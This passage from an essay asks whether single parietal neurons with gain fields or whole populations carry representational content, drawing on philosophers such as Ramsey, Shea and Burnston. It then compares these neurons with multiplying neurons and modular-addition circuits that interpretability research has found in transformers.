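A network trained to convert coordinates behaves in accordance with the rule that head-centred location is retinal location plus eye position, although no part of it encodes the rule explicitly. Ramsey describes such tacit representation as a close link between what a system is disposed to do and information it holds "inexplicitly", but objects that all sorts of physical things have dispositions without representing anything. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water.

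Morgan replies that Ramsey misleadingly pictures explicit information as something like a word printed on a page. A symbol in an ordinary computer may be scattered across the memory, and it is that symbol because of how the processor reads it. If such a symbol can represent something, then a network's knowledge being spread out and dependent on how the network uses it does not show that the network represents nothing.

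But a single unit does not contain whatever the connections represent. In the trigonometric example described earlier, a readout gets the cosine of either *r* + *e* or *r* − *e* from the same two units, depending on whether its two weights have opposite signs or the same sign. The units are the same in both cases, and neither weight alone determines which cosine the readout gets.

### The unit as a step in a calculation

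A single unit has its best chance of meeting Ramsey's standard under the input-output notion. As Sprevak explains it, the argument starts from the fact that people turn some representations into others, such as when they hear a question and speak an answer. If the brain does this through a computation made up of smaller ones, the smaller ones also need representations as inputs and outputs. For example, someone working out the price of three coffees at £4 each and a cake at £2 first gets 12 and then 14. The 12 is an intermediate result that represents the price of the coffees.

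Some ways of changing coordinates would produce such intermediate results. If a light is 30° to the right of gaze, the eyes point 20° to the right and the head is turned 10° to the left, a brain could add 30° and 20° to get 50°, then subtract 10° to get the light's location relative to the trunk. A state that carried the 50° from one step to the next would represent the light's location relative to the head.

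The basis-function model leaves out this intermediate result. Pouget and Sejnowski suggest that the parietal cortex may provide a general-purpose representation of retinal location and eye position, rather than compute locations in any particular frame. In the earlier example from their model, with the light and the eyes in these same positions, a unit that prefers lights at 12° on the retina multiplied 0.607 by 0.818 and output 0.496.

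This number is an intermediate result, most simply described as the value of a mathematical function. It is neither an angle nor a place. A defender of the conjunctive reading could instead interpret 0.607 as how close the light is to 12° on the retina, and 0.818 as how far the eyes have turned to the right. The product would then measure how well the situation meets both conditions. The calculation is the same under either description, so dividing it into stages does not show which is correct.

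The argument also requires the process to start with representations. A spoken question is a representation, but a light on the retina is not, and neither is the reach that ends the process. Anyone applying the argument here would first have to show that the signals for retinal location and eye position represent something. Shagrir's argument about eye control might show this for eye position.

Morgan doubts that Ramsey has described this kind of explanation correctly. Theorists divide a capacity into simpler steps to avoid positing an inner interpreter that already has the whole capacity. Morgan argues that this works only if the steps do not represent the things that the whole capacity is about. If Morgan is right, we should expect that 0.496 is not a location, but being a step in locating a light also gives the unit no content about locations.

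### Fitting an algorithm and being about the world

Even the claim that the unit represents a number needs support, because numbers can describe almost any physical process. The philosopher Rick Grush raised this problem in *The Semantic Challenge to Computational Neuroscience* (2001), criticising a definition by Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski. Under that definition, a physical system computes a function *f* if its inputs correspond to *x*, its outputs correspond to *y*, and *f*(*x*) = *y*. The planets meet this definition because their movements follow mathematical laws, but the solar system does not compute its own orbits.

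*On Facing Up to the Semantic Challenge* (Lappi, 2005) summarises Grush's distinction between two ways of assigning meanings to brain states. In "a-semantics", the states match the steps of some algorithm. In "e-semantics", they match things in the environment and stand in for them. Grush holds that only e-semantics makes a process a genuine computation.

The unit's activity of 0.496 has a clear place in a-semantics because it matches a term in the basis-function equations. For e-semantics, it would also have to stand in for something in the environment. The model's input and output are better candidates, since the light really is 30° from the line of gaze and 50° from straight ahead of the head. The unit's activity is a Gaussian of one angle multiplied by a sigmoid of another. This product also depends on real angles, but the only reason to single it out is that the method of calculation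 uses it.

Lappi's written version, *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge*, discusses two examples from Grush's chapter, the solar system and a model of a bullfrog nerve cell. Grush saw no difference in kind between that model and the computer simulations that meteorologists and economists use. NeuWrite West's *What does it mean to represent?* connects the challenge with the Zipser-Andersen network and describes another of Grush's examples, the pressure-sensitive cells in an animal's feet. These cells fire more when the animal is heavier, so they also carry information about how much it has eaten, but it would be strange to say they represent its last meal.

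In *Space, time and objects*, Grush discusses Pouget's basis-function model and interprets remapping in LIP as a prediction. On this view, a full set of remapping neurons, covering the whole visual field, would form an "emulator", an internal model that the brain can use alongside the world or in place of it. In the abstract of a 1997 paper listed on PhilPeople, Grush says that whether a state is a representation depends on how a system uses it, not on what causes it or what information it carries. By this standard, a gain field is not enough to make a neuron a representation, though the neuron could be part of a model that represents.

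Lappi agrees with Grush that a-semantics is inadequate but thinks e-semantics requires too much of the environment. Brown objects, for example, share no physical property that sets them apart from everything else. They form a category only for animals with a certain kind of colour vision. Lappi therefore proposes "c-semantics", in which content depends on both the environment and the organism.

If Lappi is right, a parietal unit could have content even though its activity matches no natural category in the world. But c-semantics also requires the unit's activity to be part of a mental representation of some subject, and Lappi does not explain how to tell when it is. The comparison with colour is also weak for spatial location, because a light's angle from the head is a physical relation whether or not any animal perceives it.

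Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, answers the problem of the solar system differently, accepting that anything can be described as a computer, even a stomach or a washing machine. Scientists describe the brain this way when they want to explain how it performs a task defined by what its states represent. The explanation works because mathematical relations among the brain's signals match those among the things represented. Changing coordinates fits this account well, since the output depends on the input signals as the light's head-centred angle depends on the retinal angle and the eye position. This correspondence links the inputs to the output and does not require each unit in between to correspond to anything.

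On Egan's view, any content scientists assign to such a unit would be only a gloss that helps them connect the mathematics with the task they want to explain.

### Units with no readable role

The neurophysiologist David Robinson reached a similar conclusion from studying eye movements. *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992) points out that engineers use neural networks to control complex systems without trying to interpret each hidden unit, while neurophysiologists "spend their careers doing just that". Robinson argued that hidden units carry "bits and scraps of signals" that reveal little about what the network does. Examples from simple eye-movement networks suggest that single units may become harder to interpret as tasks become more complex. He concluded that explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile, and that neuroscientists may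 have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels.

Gain fields are a partial exception. Experimenters can describe many parietal cells with a receptive field and a simple dependence on eye position, and this description helped Zipser, Andersen and later modellers work out what the cells might do. But the description covers only what makes a cell fire, and the cell's role also depends on its outgoing connections.

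Robinson's argument is mainly about what scientists can find out. A unit that nobody can interpret might still represent something, as a word in an undeciphered script does. Having a clear role does not make something a representation either, since a firing pin has one and represents nothing. Robinson therefore gives neuroscientists a reason to stop looking for each unit's content, but the no-content reading depends on Ramsey's stronger claim that individual units have no content.

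### Extending the argument to populations

Ramsey extends the argument beyond single cells. Ramsey concludes that if networks of the kind under discussion turn out to be the right theory of the mind, the mind contains no representations of the kind that beliefs would have to be. In a comment on Piccinini's review, Ramsey stresses that this conclusion is conditional and says the aim is to defend representation against a "creeping deflationism" in which almost everything counts as a representational system. Tonneau argues in another review that Ramsey's analysis casts doubt on every notion of internal representation, including the two that Ramsey accepts.

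The reasons for denying content to a single gain-modulated unit do not necessarily apply to the population. One unit's activity does not determine the light's location, but the pattern across many units can determine both retinal location and eye position. The pattern is also a better candidate for the input-output notion, because one stage passes it to the next, and for the structural notion, because distances between patterns can match distances in space. Extending the argument to populations would require showing that the brain does not use this structure, or that its use of the structure is no more representational than a firing pin's operation.

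It would also have to explain reaching without mentioning what the patterns are about. Because of noise and changes in eye position, a light at one place relative to the head can produce many different patterns, all of which should send the hand to roughly the same place if the head and body stay still. Someone who thinks the population represents locations can say that these patterns all indicate a light at that place. Ramsey could answer that they have the same effect because of how the readout's weights combine them. But the readout acquired those weights through errors in locating targets, so a full causal explanation would still have to mention where the targets were. The dispute would then be over whether this relation to the targets amounts to content or is only part of the causal history, as the designer's intentions are for the firing pin.

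## The case that content belongs to the population

Shea's theory of representation allows either a single neuron or a population to be a vehicle of content, so it is a good way to test the intermediate-stage reading, which assigns content to the population and not to the single neuron.

Shea's theory applies to systems with a task, meaning an outcome that they achieve under varied conditions and that evolution, learning or their own survival has stabilised. Shea holds that an internal state represents a condition if a relation between the two, such as a correlation, directly explains how the system's algorithm performs its task. One example is an imaginary robot that moves along a line to a power source. One component tracks the robot's position and another tracks the source's. A third subtracts the robot's position from the source's, and a fourth converts the difference into a speed. If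 the robot is 3 metres along the line and the source is at 10 metres, the third component represents a distance of 7 metres.

These components also correlate with other things. If the light dims steadily along the line, the component for the robot's position also correlates with brightness. But brightness helps explain the robot's success only because it depends on position, so Shea takes the content to be position.

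In the robot, different stages have different contents, as the subtraction requires. The coordinate change *a* = *r* + *e* would work the same way if the brain used one component each for retinal location, eye position and head-centred location. But Pouget and Sejnowski's model has 121 gain-modulated units between its inputs and outputs, and what they represent is less obvious.

### What the middle stage would represent

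One answer is that the population represents both retinal location and eye position, since the pattern of activity across the layer is enough to determine both. In the earlier example, the light is 30° to the right of gaze and the eyes point 20° to the right. Two units that both reach half their maximum gain at an eye position of 8°, but prefer lights at 12° and 0° on the retina, have activities of 0.496 and 0.204, a ratio of 2.43. Eye position scales both activities by the same factor, so this ratio depends only on where the light falls on the retina. Similarly, the ratio between two units with the same preferred retinal location but different gain curves depends only on eye position. Without noise, three suitable units are enough to determine both angles.

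This content would also explain the pattern of errors. If the eye-position signal is wrong by 10°, the head-centred output should be wrong by 10° while the eye-centred output stays correct. Shea considers such selective errors a reason to treat representations as real parts of a system, because a mistake about one thing affects only the later steps that depend on it.

Shea's theory allows single cells to have content. Certain cells in a frog's eye each trigger a tongue strike at a particular place, and Shea argues that each represents a fly at that place. A gain-modulated unit, however, does not trigger a particular response by itself. In the example above, 56 of the 121 units are above 10% of their maximum activity, and the output depends on all of them. One unit's activity is also compatible with a curve of different combinations of light and eye position, and Shea considers arbitrary collections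 of alternatives poor candidates for content because they explain little.

The answer would be different if each unit responded to only one combination of light and eye position, as in a look-up table. Shea discusses a similar case, a network called ALCOVE that sorts objects into categories and whose hidden units each respond to one familiar object. Shea concludes that each unit represents its object, rather than the object's visual features or category, because this best explains how the network gets from features to categories. The narrower the tuning of parietal neurons, the better Shea's theory supports the conjunctive reading.

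Pouget and Sejnowski sometimes suggest instead that the layer represents the light's location in every reference frame at once. On Shea's theory, this attributes too much content to the layer, because a correlation that plays no part in the system's behaviour is not content. The same 121 units could supply *r* − *e* or *r* + 2*e*, but if nothing in the brain uses these quantities, the layer does not represent them.

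Even for the frames the brain uses, attributing a single content to the layer may explain more than attributing a separate content for each frame. People can compare the number of tones they hear with the number of objects they see, apparently because one register in the parietal cortex records both. Shea argues that this register represents number in general, rather than the number of tones for one purpose and the number of objects for another. By the same reasoning, a layer that serves both eye-centred and head-centred readouts would represent the combination of retinal location and eye position, which determines both locations.

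The remaining answer is that the layer represents nothing until a readout extracts something. Shea would agree that the content depends on how the system uses the layer, but not that it appears only on extraction. On his account, states count as the same representation if the system processes them in the same way. Suppose the only readout were head-centred. Two lights at the same place relative to the head would have the same effect even if they fell on different parts of the retina, and both patterns of activity would plausibly represent only that place. If there is also an eye-centred readout, the system processes the two patterns differently, and the two outputs together determine both retinal position and eye position. The case that the layer represents this pair therefore depends on the brain having at least two such readouts.

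### Contents without separate parts

Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, accepts much of Shea's theory but objects to the way it divides up the brain. Burnston calls the target "algorithmic homuncularism" and attributes two commitments to it:

1. Injective mapping: each content in the algorithm has its own vehicle, physically separate from the others.
2. Causal isomorphism: each step of the algorithm corresponds to a particular causal relation between those vehicles.

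The main counterexample is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched red and green dots drift left or right, and a cue indicated whether to respond to the colour or the motion. The activity of most recorded prefrontal neurons depended on a mixture of colour, motion, cue and choice. The experimenters therefore treated the whole population's activity as one point in a space with a dimension for each neuron. They used principal components analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation, and looked for directions in this space that tracked each variable.

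When motion mattered, it pushed the point towards one choice or the other. Colour also moved the point, but not consistently towards either choice. When colour mattered, the roles reversed. A network trained on the same task behaved similarly. A brief pulse of relevant information moved its activity lastingly towards a choice, whereas an irrelevant pulse displaced it only temporarily.

Shea divides this system into one vehicle for the cue and another that varies with both colour and motion. Burnston replies that the data do not favour this division over three vehicles, or over a single vehicle that varies in three ways. The population also never carries one of these contents without the others, so the algorithm's steps do not correspond to separate stages.

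Burnston makes a similar point about the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Some cells there seem to represent the value of the option an animal chooses, because their activity correlates with it. In a 2015 experiment by Hunt and colleagues, that correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how quickly activity rose across the whole population. The apparent value signal may therefore be a by-product of the decision rather than a separate step in it.

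Burnston still regards representations as real. On this view, two variables have distinct vehicles if they have distinct effects on how the population's activity evolves and those effects enable the system to perform its task. The vehicles can be patterns or trajectories of activity in exactly the same cells. In *A Defense of Algorithmic Homuncularism*, Kinsey (2022) disputes Burnston's interpretation of the data and defends an explanation in sequential steps. Kinsey argues that analyses of whole populations are compatible with assigning different contents to different components.

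All of Burnston's cases are prefrontal, so applying the objection to parietal gain fields extends it. It fits the basis-function layer well because retinal location and eye position affect the same 121 units. These two variables also meet Burnston's condition of having distinct effects. In Pouget and Sejnowski's model, small changes in retinal location and eye position move the population's activity in nearly perpendicular directions. If the eyes turn while the light stays still, the activity follows a path along which the head-centred output remains constant.

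But the objection does not show that this network lacks stages, because its inputs, basis functions and outputs are separate groups of units, and signals pass through them in order. Both commitments could be true at the level of whole layers. They are harder to defend for the two-way network of Deneve and colleagues, in which every layer influences the others until the activity settles.

According to *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that neuroscientists can identify vehicles only by first assigning them a content, since they search for signals that correlate with a variable they have already chosen. In the parietal population, experimenters would find directions for retinal location and eye position if they looked for those variables, and a direction for head-centred location if they looked for that instead, so the analysis alone cannot show which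 description is right.

### Changing the basis

A mathematical argument supports assigning content to the population. Let *h* be the list of activities in the layer and *w* the list of a readout's weights, so that the output is *w* · *h*. Let *M* be any matrix that replaces the activities with weighted mixtures of them, as long as the original activities can be recovered from the mixtures. Then

*w* · *h* = (*wM*⁻¹) · (*Mh*)

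The readout would give exactly the same output if it received the mixtures and had correspondingly adjusted weights.

The two trigonometric units from earlier, cos *r* cos *e* and sin *r* sin *e*, illustrate this. The table gives their activities and the two mixtures, their sum and difference, for the same light and eye positions as before.

| Description of the layer | First activity | Second activity | Weights | Output |
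|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.814 | 0.171 | 1 and −1 | 0.643 |
| Sum and difference | 0.985 | 0.643 | 0 and 1 | 0.643 |

Each original unit depends on a combination of retinal location and eye position. In the second description, one activity depends only on *r* − *e* and the other only on *r* + *e*, the head-centred location. A weighted sum can produce the same outputs from either pair. The outputs of a linear readout therefore give no reason to single out the individual units, or to prefer "light here and eyes there" to "light at this angle from the head" as a description of the layer.

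A threshold applied after the sum makes no difference, because the sum is the same in both cases. But the argument fails if the receiving neuron combines some inputs nonlinearly before summing them all, as may happen in its dendrites. Learning can also differ between the two descriptions. Under the delta rule, learning would follow the same course if *M* only rotated the space of activities, but if *M* stretched the space, some outputs would be easier to learn than others.

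The main reply is that, in a network such as Zipser and Andersen's, the sigmoid acts on each unit's summed input separately. If *x* is the list of inputs, *W* the matrix of weights and *φ* the sigmoid, the layer computes *φ*(*Wx*). Mixing these activities with a matrix *M* gives *Mφ*(*Wx*), which another layer of sigmoid units generally would not produce.

The same applies to units that multiply. Each original unit in the table is a function of *r* times a function of *e*, but their difference, cos(*r* + *e*), is not. It equals 1 when both angles are 0°, 0 when *r* is 90° and *e* is 0°, and −1 when both are 90°. If it were such a product, the factor for *r* would have to be 0 at 90° to give the second value, and the third value would then also be 0. Some mixtures are products, such as the sum of units that share the same gain curve, but most are not.

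The individual unit therefore has a special role in how the brain computes the layer's activity, but not in how a linear readout uses that activity. If content depends mainly on what causes a state, as in Eliasmith's and Usher's theories, the unit is a natural candidate for having content, because it combines the signals for retinal location and eye position. If content also depends on how later processing uses the state, as in Shea's theory, the population is the better candidate. The unit's special role also doesn't answer Ramsey's challenge, because a mere relay can combine its inputs nonlinearly.

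### Experiments that could separate the readings

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists already routinely observe and manipulate representations. They set three conditions for a sensory representation: a signal must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must systematically match similar external states, and there must be evidence that the system uses the signal to guide behaviour. The population of neurons with gain fields clearly meets the first two conditions. Showing that it meets the third requires experiments that change its activity.

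Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that such experiments do not establish representations independently of theory. A scientist may be able to observe a neuron firing with an electrode, but classifying the firing as a representation depends on an account of what representations are. This limits what any experiment on gain fields can settle, because someone who regards the neurons as relays can accept the same causal facts. Experiments can still show whether those facts fit better with content in single units or in populations.

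In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that talk of representation helps scientists by letting them use the structure of one domain as a model of the brain's causal structure. On this view, the dispute would become a more practical question of whether a model built from separate conjunctions or one built from population patterns better matches what happens when experimenters intervene.

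One possible experiment is to silence a single neuron. In the two-unit example, silencing the unit with an activity of 0.171 leaves both readouts at 0.814, the cosine of about 35°. The readout for *r* + *e* should indicate 50°, so it is about 15° too small. The readout for *r* − *e* should indicate 10°, so it is about 25° too large. The error depends on the readout's weights as well as on what the lost unit responded to. In a large population, losing one neuron would usually cause small errors across many combinations of light and eye positions. If an animal instead failed at only one combination, that would favour the conjunctive reading.

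A more demanding experiment would change the activity of many neurons together to produce the population pattern that normally occurs when the eyes point 10° further right. If the brain uses this pattern as the intermediate-stage reading suggests, a reach based on head-centred location should land 10° too far right, while an eye movement based on eye-centred location should stay accurate.

The change-of-basis argument leads to a sharper test. Suppose a readout gives one neuron a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1. Raising the first neuron's activity by 0.1 should change the output as much as raising the second's by 0.2, even if the two neurons prefer quite different combinations of light and eye position. Some large changes should have no effect at all. With two readouts from a layer of 121 units, there are 119 independent directions in which the layer's activity could change without altering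 either output. If behaviour followed these predictions, it would depend on the population's pattern of activity and not on which neurons produced it.

Experimenters could also train an animal on a task that requires a new readout, using only some combinations of light and eye position, and then test it on the others. If each neuron responded to a single combination, the animal would have to learn a separate connection for each and should fail on those it had not practised. Broadly tuned neurons would let it generalise. The experimenters would need to check that the neurons' tuning had not changed during training. If it had not, the pair of light and eye position would remain a plausible content of the layer throughout, whereas on the view that each readout adds a content, the layer would have gained one.

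Experiments on the parietal cortex have used a coarser method, injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences the neurons around the injection site. *Effect of reversible inactivation of macaque lateral intraparietal area* describes injections into LIP in two monkeys. Eye movements to remembered targets fell short when the targets were above or on the side opposite the injection. The effects began within 10 to 30 minutes and usually disappeared after five or six hours.

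The silencing experiment described earlier tested single eye movements from three starting positions as well as two successive movements. Silencing LIP impaired the single movements about equally from every starting position, unlike the second of two successive movements. LIP therefore seems to support both a task that needs only eye-centred location and one that also needs eye position. This would be expected if a single population served two readouts, which is the condition for its content to be the pair. But different neurons within LIP could also serve the two tasks.

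*Motor role of parietal cortex in a monkey model of hemispatial neglect* compares LIP with the parietal reach region. Silencing LIP with muscimol biased the monkeys' choice of target when they responded with an eye movement, and silencing the reach region did so when they responded with an arm movement. This counts against a single general-purpose population that guides both the eyes and the arms, although each area could still contain a general-purpose population with several readouts. The experiment measured which target the monkeys chose, so it is weaker evidence about how they located it. Because muscimol silences whole groups of neurons, none of these results can show whether the content belongs to single neurons or to the population.

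## How a transformer's MLP layer combines two quantities

Experimenters can silence patches of parietal cortex, but they rarely know how the neurons there connect to one another. In a transformer, they can read every weight and change the activity of any hidden unit, so they can trace how a middle layer combines two quantities.

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has its own list of numbers, the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while an MLP layer works on each position separately, in three steps:

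1. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream.
2. It applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.
3. The result multiplies the neuron's output vector, a fixed list of weights, and the layer adds all these vectors to the residual stream.

If **x** is the residual stream, **w**ᵢ the weights with which neuron *i* reads it, *φ* the nonlinear function and **u**ᵢ the output vector, then

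**x**new = **x** + Σ *φ*(**w**ᵢ · **x**) **u**ᵢ

Such neurons add their inputs, as the hidden units of the Zipser-Andersen network do, but a few of them together can multiply. Suppose the residual stream contains two quantities, *p* and *q*. If one neuron squares *p* + *q* and another squares *p* − *q*, the difference between their activities is

(*p* + *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)² = 4*pq*

With *p* = 3 and *q* = 2, this is 25 − 1 = 24. ReLU does not square its input, but several ReLU neurons with different thresholds can approximate a square.

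### Gated neurons

Many recent language models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use neurons that multiply directly. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe how they work. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two:

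activity = Swish(**w**gate · **x**) × (**w**in · **x**)

Here **x** is the residual stream after normalisation rescales it. Swish(*z*) is *z* / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which is *z* multiplied by a sigmoid. It is close to zero when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large and positive. Pouget and Sejnowski's model worked equally well with gains of roughly this shape.

| Gate sum | Swish of gate sum | Other sum | Activity |
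|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

The neuron's activity is a product of two functions of the input, as in a gain field. Unlike a firing rate, it can be negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector from the residual stream.

A more important difference is that both factors read the same vector. In a gain field, one factor depends on retinal location and the other on eye position. A gated neuron has this form only if its weights happen to separate the two variables. In general, each sum can contain both:

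activity = (*αp* + *βq*) × Swish(*γp* + *δq*)

If all four weights are 1, the activity depends only on *p* + *q*, so neither variable is the signal or the gain. Normalisation also lets a third quantity in the residual stream change the scale of both sums.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 models. The type they call a conditional enrichment neuron is most like a gain field. In their example, the neuron measures how strongly the model predicts "review" as the next word, and its gate detects whether the model predicts a verb. If the model predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens the signal for "review" already in the residual stream, whether that signal makes the word more or less likely.

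Many neurons, however, have two reading vectors that are nearly perpendicular but seem to stand for the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking". A multiplying neuron therefore need not combine two different variables, even when its weights make it look as if it does.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, compare a different kind of scaling with cortical gain fields. They adapt a language model to a new subject by multiplying each MLP neuron's activity by a learned constant. This preserves what each neuron responds to, but the constants are the same for every input, whereas the scaling in a gain field changes whenever the eyes move.

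### Leaving out the nonlinear function

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without Swish, so each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) found that language models with bilinear layers perform as well as models with Swish gates when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

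The advantage is that researchers can work out what a bilinear layer computes from its weights, without running it on examples. Each neuron's activity is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any direction in the layer's output, a table called an interaction matrix lists how much each pair contributes. A standard method, eigendecomposition, then rewrites the output as

Σ *λ*ᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **x**)²

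where the **v**ᵢ are perpendicular directions in the input and the *λ*ᵢ are their weights. Often only a few of the *λ*ᵢ are large. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues could discard all but a handful of terms per digit with almost no loss of accuracy.

They also trained a bilinear network on a puzzle from an interpretability competition. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. A single direction was enough, because squaring gives a large result for both a strong positive match and a strong negative one. In a small language model, they found a circuit that reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after "not".

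For a neuron that multiplies *p* by *q*, the decomposition is

*pq* = ¼(*p* + *q*)² − ¼(*p* − *q*)²

The two squaring neurons performed this same calculation, so one multiplying neuron and two squaring neurons can make exactly the same contribution to the residual stream. The nonlinear part of a bilinear layer's computation therefore does not single out one set of neurons, unlike the sigmoid in the Zipser-Andersen network.

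The method does not apply directly to the gated layers in most current language models, because Swish introduces more complicated interactions.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The closest known parallel to the basis-function model is a small transformer that learned modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used 113 as the divisor, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers, it learned to add the rest.

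The network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn returns to the same point, the sum is reduced modulo 113. For numbers *a* and *b*, the network forms products of sines and cosines and combines them into cos *w*(*a* + *b*), as the readout in the earlier trigonometric example did for *r* + *e*. The constant *w* sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights then compute cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is largest when *c* is correct.

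One circle would barely distinguish neighbouring answers, so the network uses five, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

The weights and activities matched this account closely. For the circle with 14 turns, one readout from the MLP neurons was approximately 44.6 cos *wa* cos *wb* − 43.6 sin *wa* sin *wb*, or about 44 times cos *w*(*a* + *b*). For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of at most two sines or cosines from a single circle explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' activities with the formulas, accuracy did not change.

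### How later work revised the account

Nanda and colleagues attributed the products to the attention and MLP layers together, but did not explain how ReLU neurons produce them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do so in a related kind of network, where attention always gives the two numbers equal weight. The MLP layer therefore receives the average of their positions on the circle.

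If the numbers are at 40° and 80°, the average points towards 60°, and the MLP layer has to double this to get the sum, 120°. Each neuron responds most to averages in one direction and adds most to the answers at twice that angle. A neuron that prefers 60° supports answers near 120°, and one that prefers 70° supports answers near 140°. Yip and colleagues showed that the total over many evenly spaced neurons approximates an integral:

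∫ ReLU[cos(*s* + *ϕ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*ϕ*) d*ϕ* = ⅔ cos(2*s* − *wc*)

Here *s* is the direction of the average, *ϕ* runs over a full circle of neurons, and 2*s* is the angle of the sum. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve, and none has to multiply the two numbers' positions.

The method fails when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. The networks compensate with additional circles around which the numbers wrap twice as many times, so that these two numbers nearly coincide.

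He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed how such neurons combine in a network without attention. They replaced ReLU with a square to simplify the mathematics. A neuron with preferred phase *ϕ* then contributes to answer *c* in proportion to

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) + 2 cos(*wc* + 2*ϕ*) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4*ϕ*)]

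Only the first term in the brackets favours the correct answer. It is the same for every neuron on that circle, while the other two terms vary with *ϕ* and cancel across the population. Four neurons with phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are enough to cancel them exactly. The factor in front remains and causes false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*, but these are smaller than the peak at the correct answer.

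He and colleagues also replaced ReLU with other functions in a trained network that added numbers modulo 23. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the exponential function. It fell to 3.6% with the cube and 4.1% with no nonlinear function, about what guessing would achieve. The cube fails because neurons with opposite phases receive inputs of opposite sign but support the same answers. Cubing preserves the sign of each input, so the neurons' contributions cancel, whereas squaring makes both positive.

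In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look for one description that covers all these networks. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that fits the neurons on every circle. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

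*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found input weights that resemble square waves instead of smooth cosines. Each neuron's output phase was still the sum of its two input phases. This structure appeared even in networks that had failed to learn addition because many of their training answers were wrong. Idealised networks reached 95.8% accuracy when built from the phases of networks with 0.40% accuracy. An orderly code in the weights therefore does not show that the network can use it successfully.

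The choice of variables also affects how orderly a network looks. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use many frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they convert multiplication to addition by treating each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent instead of size reveals clear groups of neurons, with one frequency per group.

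### Addition and counting in language models

Large language models do ordinary addition, so they must represent a number's size as well as its remainder. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found these models also use periodic codes, with numbers arranged along a helix. Position along the helix can indicate size, and the angle around it can indicate a remainder, such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition in language models as trigonometry on this helix. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) instead conclude that the models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics". The algorithm found in the small networks may therefore be only part of how large ones add.

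Gurnee and colleagues studied a comparison between two quantities in work that Anthropic first published in October 2025. When text has a fixed line width, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where each line will end. In one example, the lines hold about 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. The model correctly starts a new line. If the next word is "tin", it continues on the same line.

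Heads, the separate units of an attention layer, do most of the counting by adding up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Five heads in the first layer give a good estimate, which heads in the second layer refine. Attention affected the count four times as much as the MLP layers did, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLP layers out of this part of the analysis.

Attention also compares the count with the line width. The count forms a curve in six dimensions of the residual stream, and the line width forms a similar curve at the positions of earlier line breaks. How strongly a head attends to another position depends on the dot product of a vector from the current position and one from the other position. If both curves were simple circles, with the count at angle *i* and the width at angle *k*, the dot product would be cos(*i* − *k*), which is largest when the angles match.

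The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so they match best when the count is slightly below the width. Attention's two factors come from different vectors, so in this respect it resembles a gain field more than a gated neuron does.

A single attention head's output is ambiguous about how many characters are left. One head, for example, responds about equally when 5 and when 17 characters are left, but several heads with different rotations together distinguish the distances.

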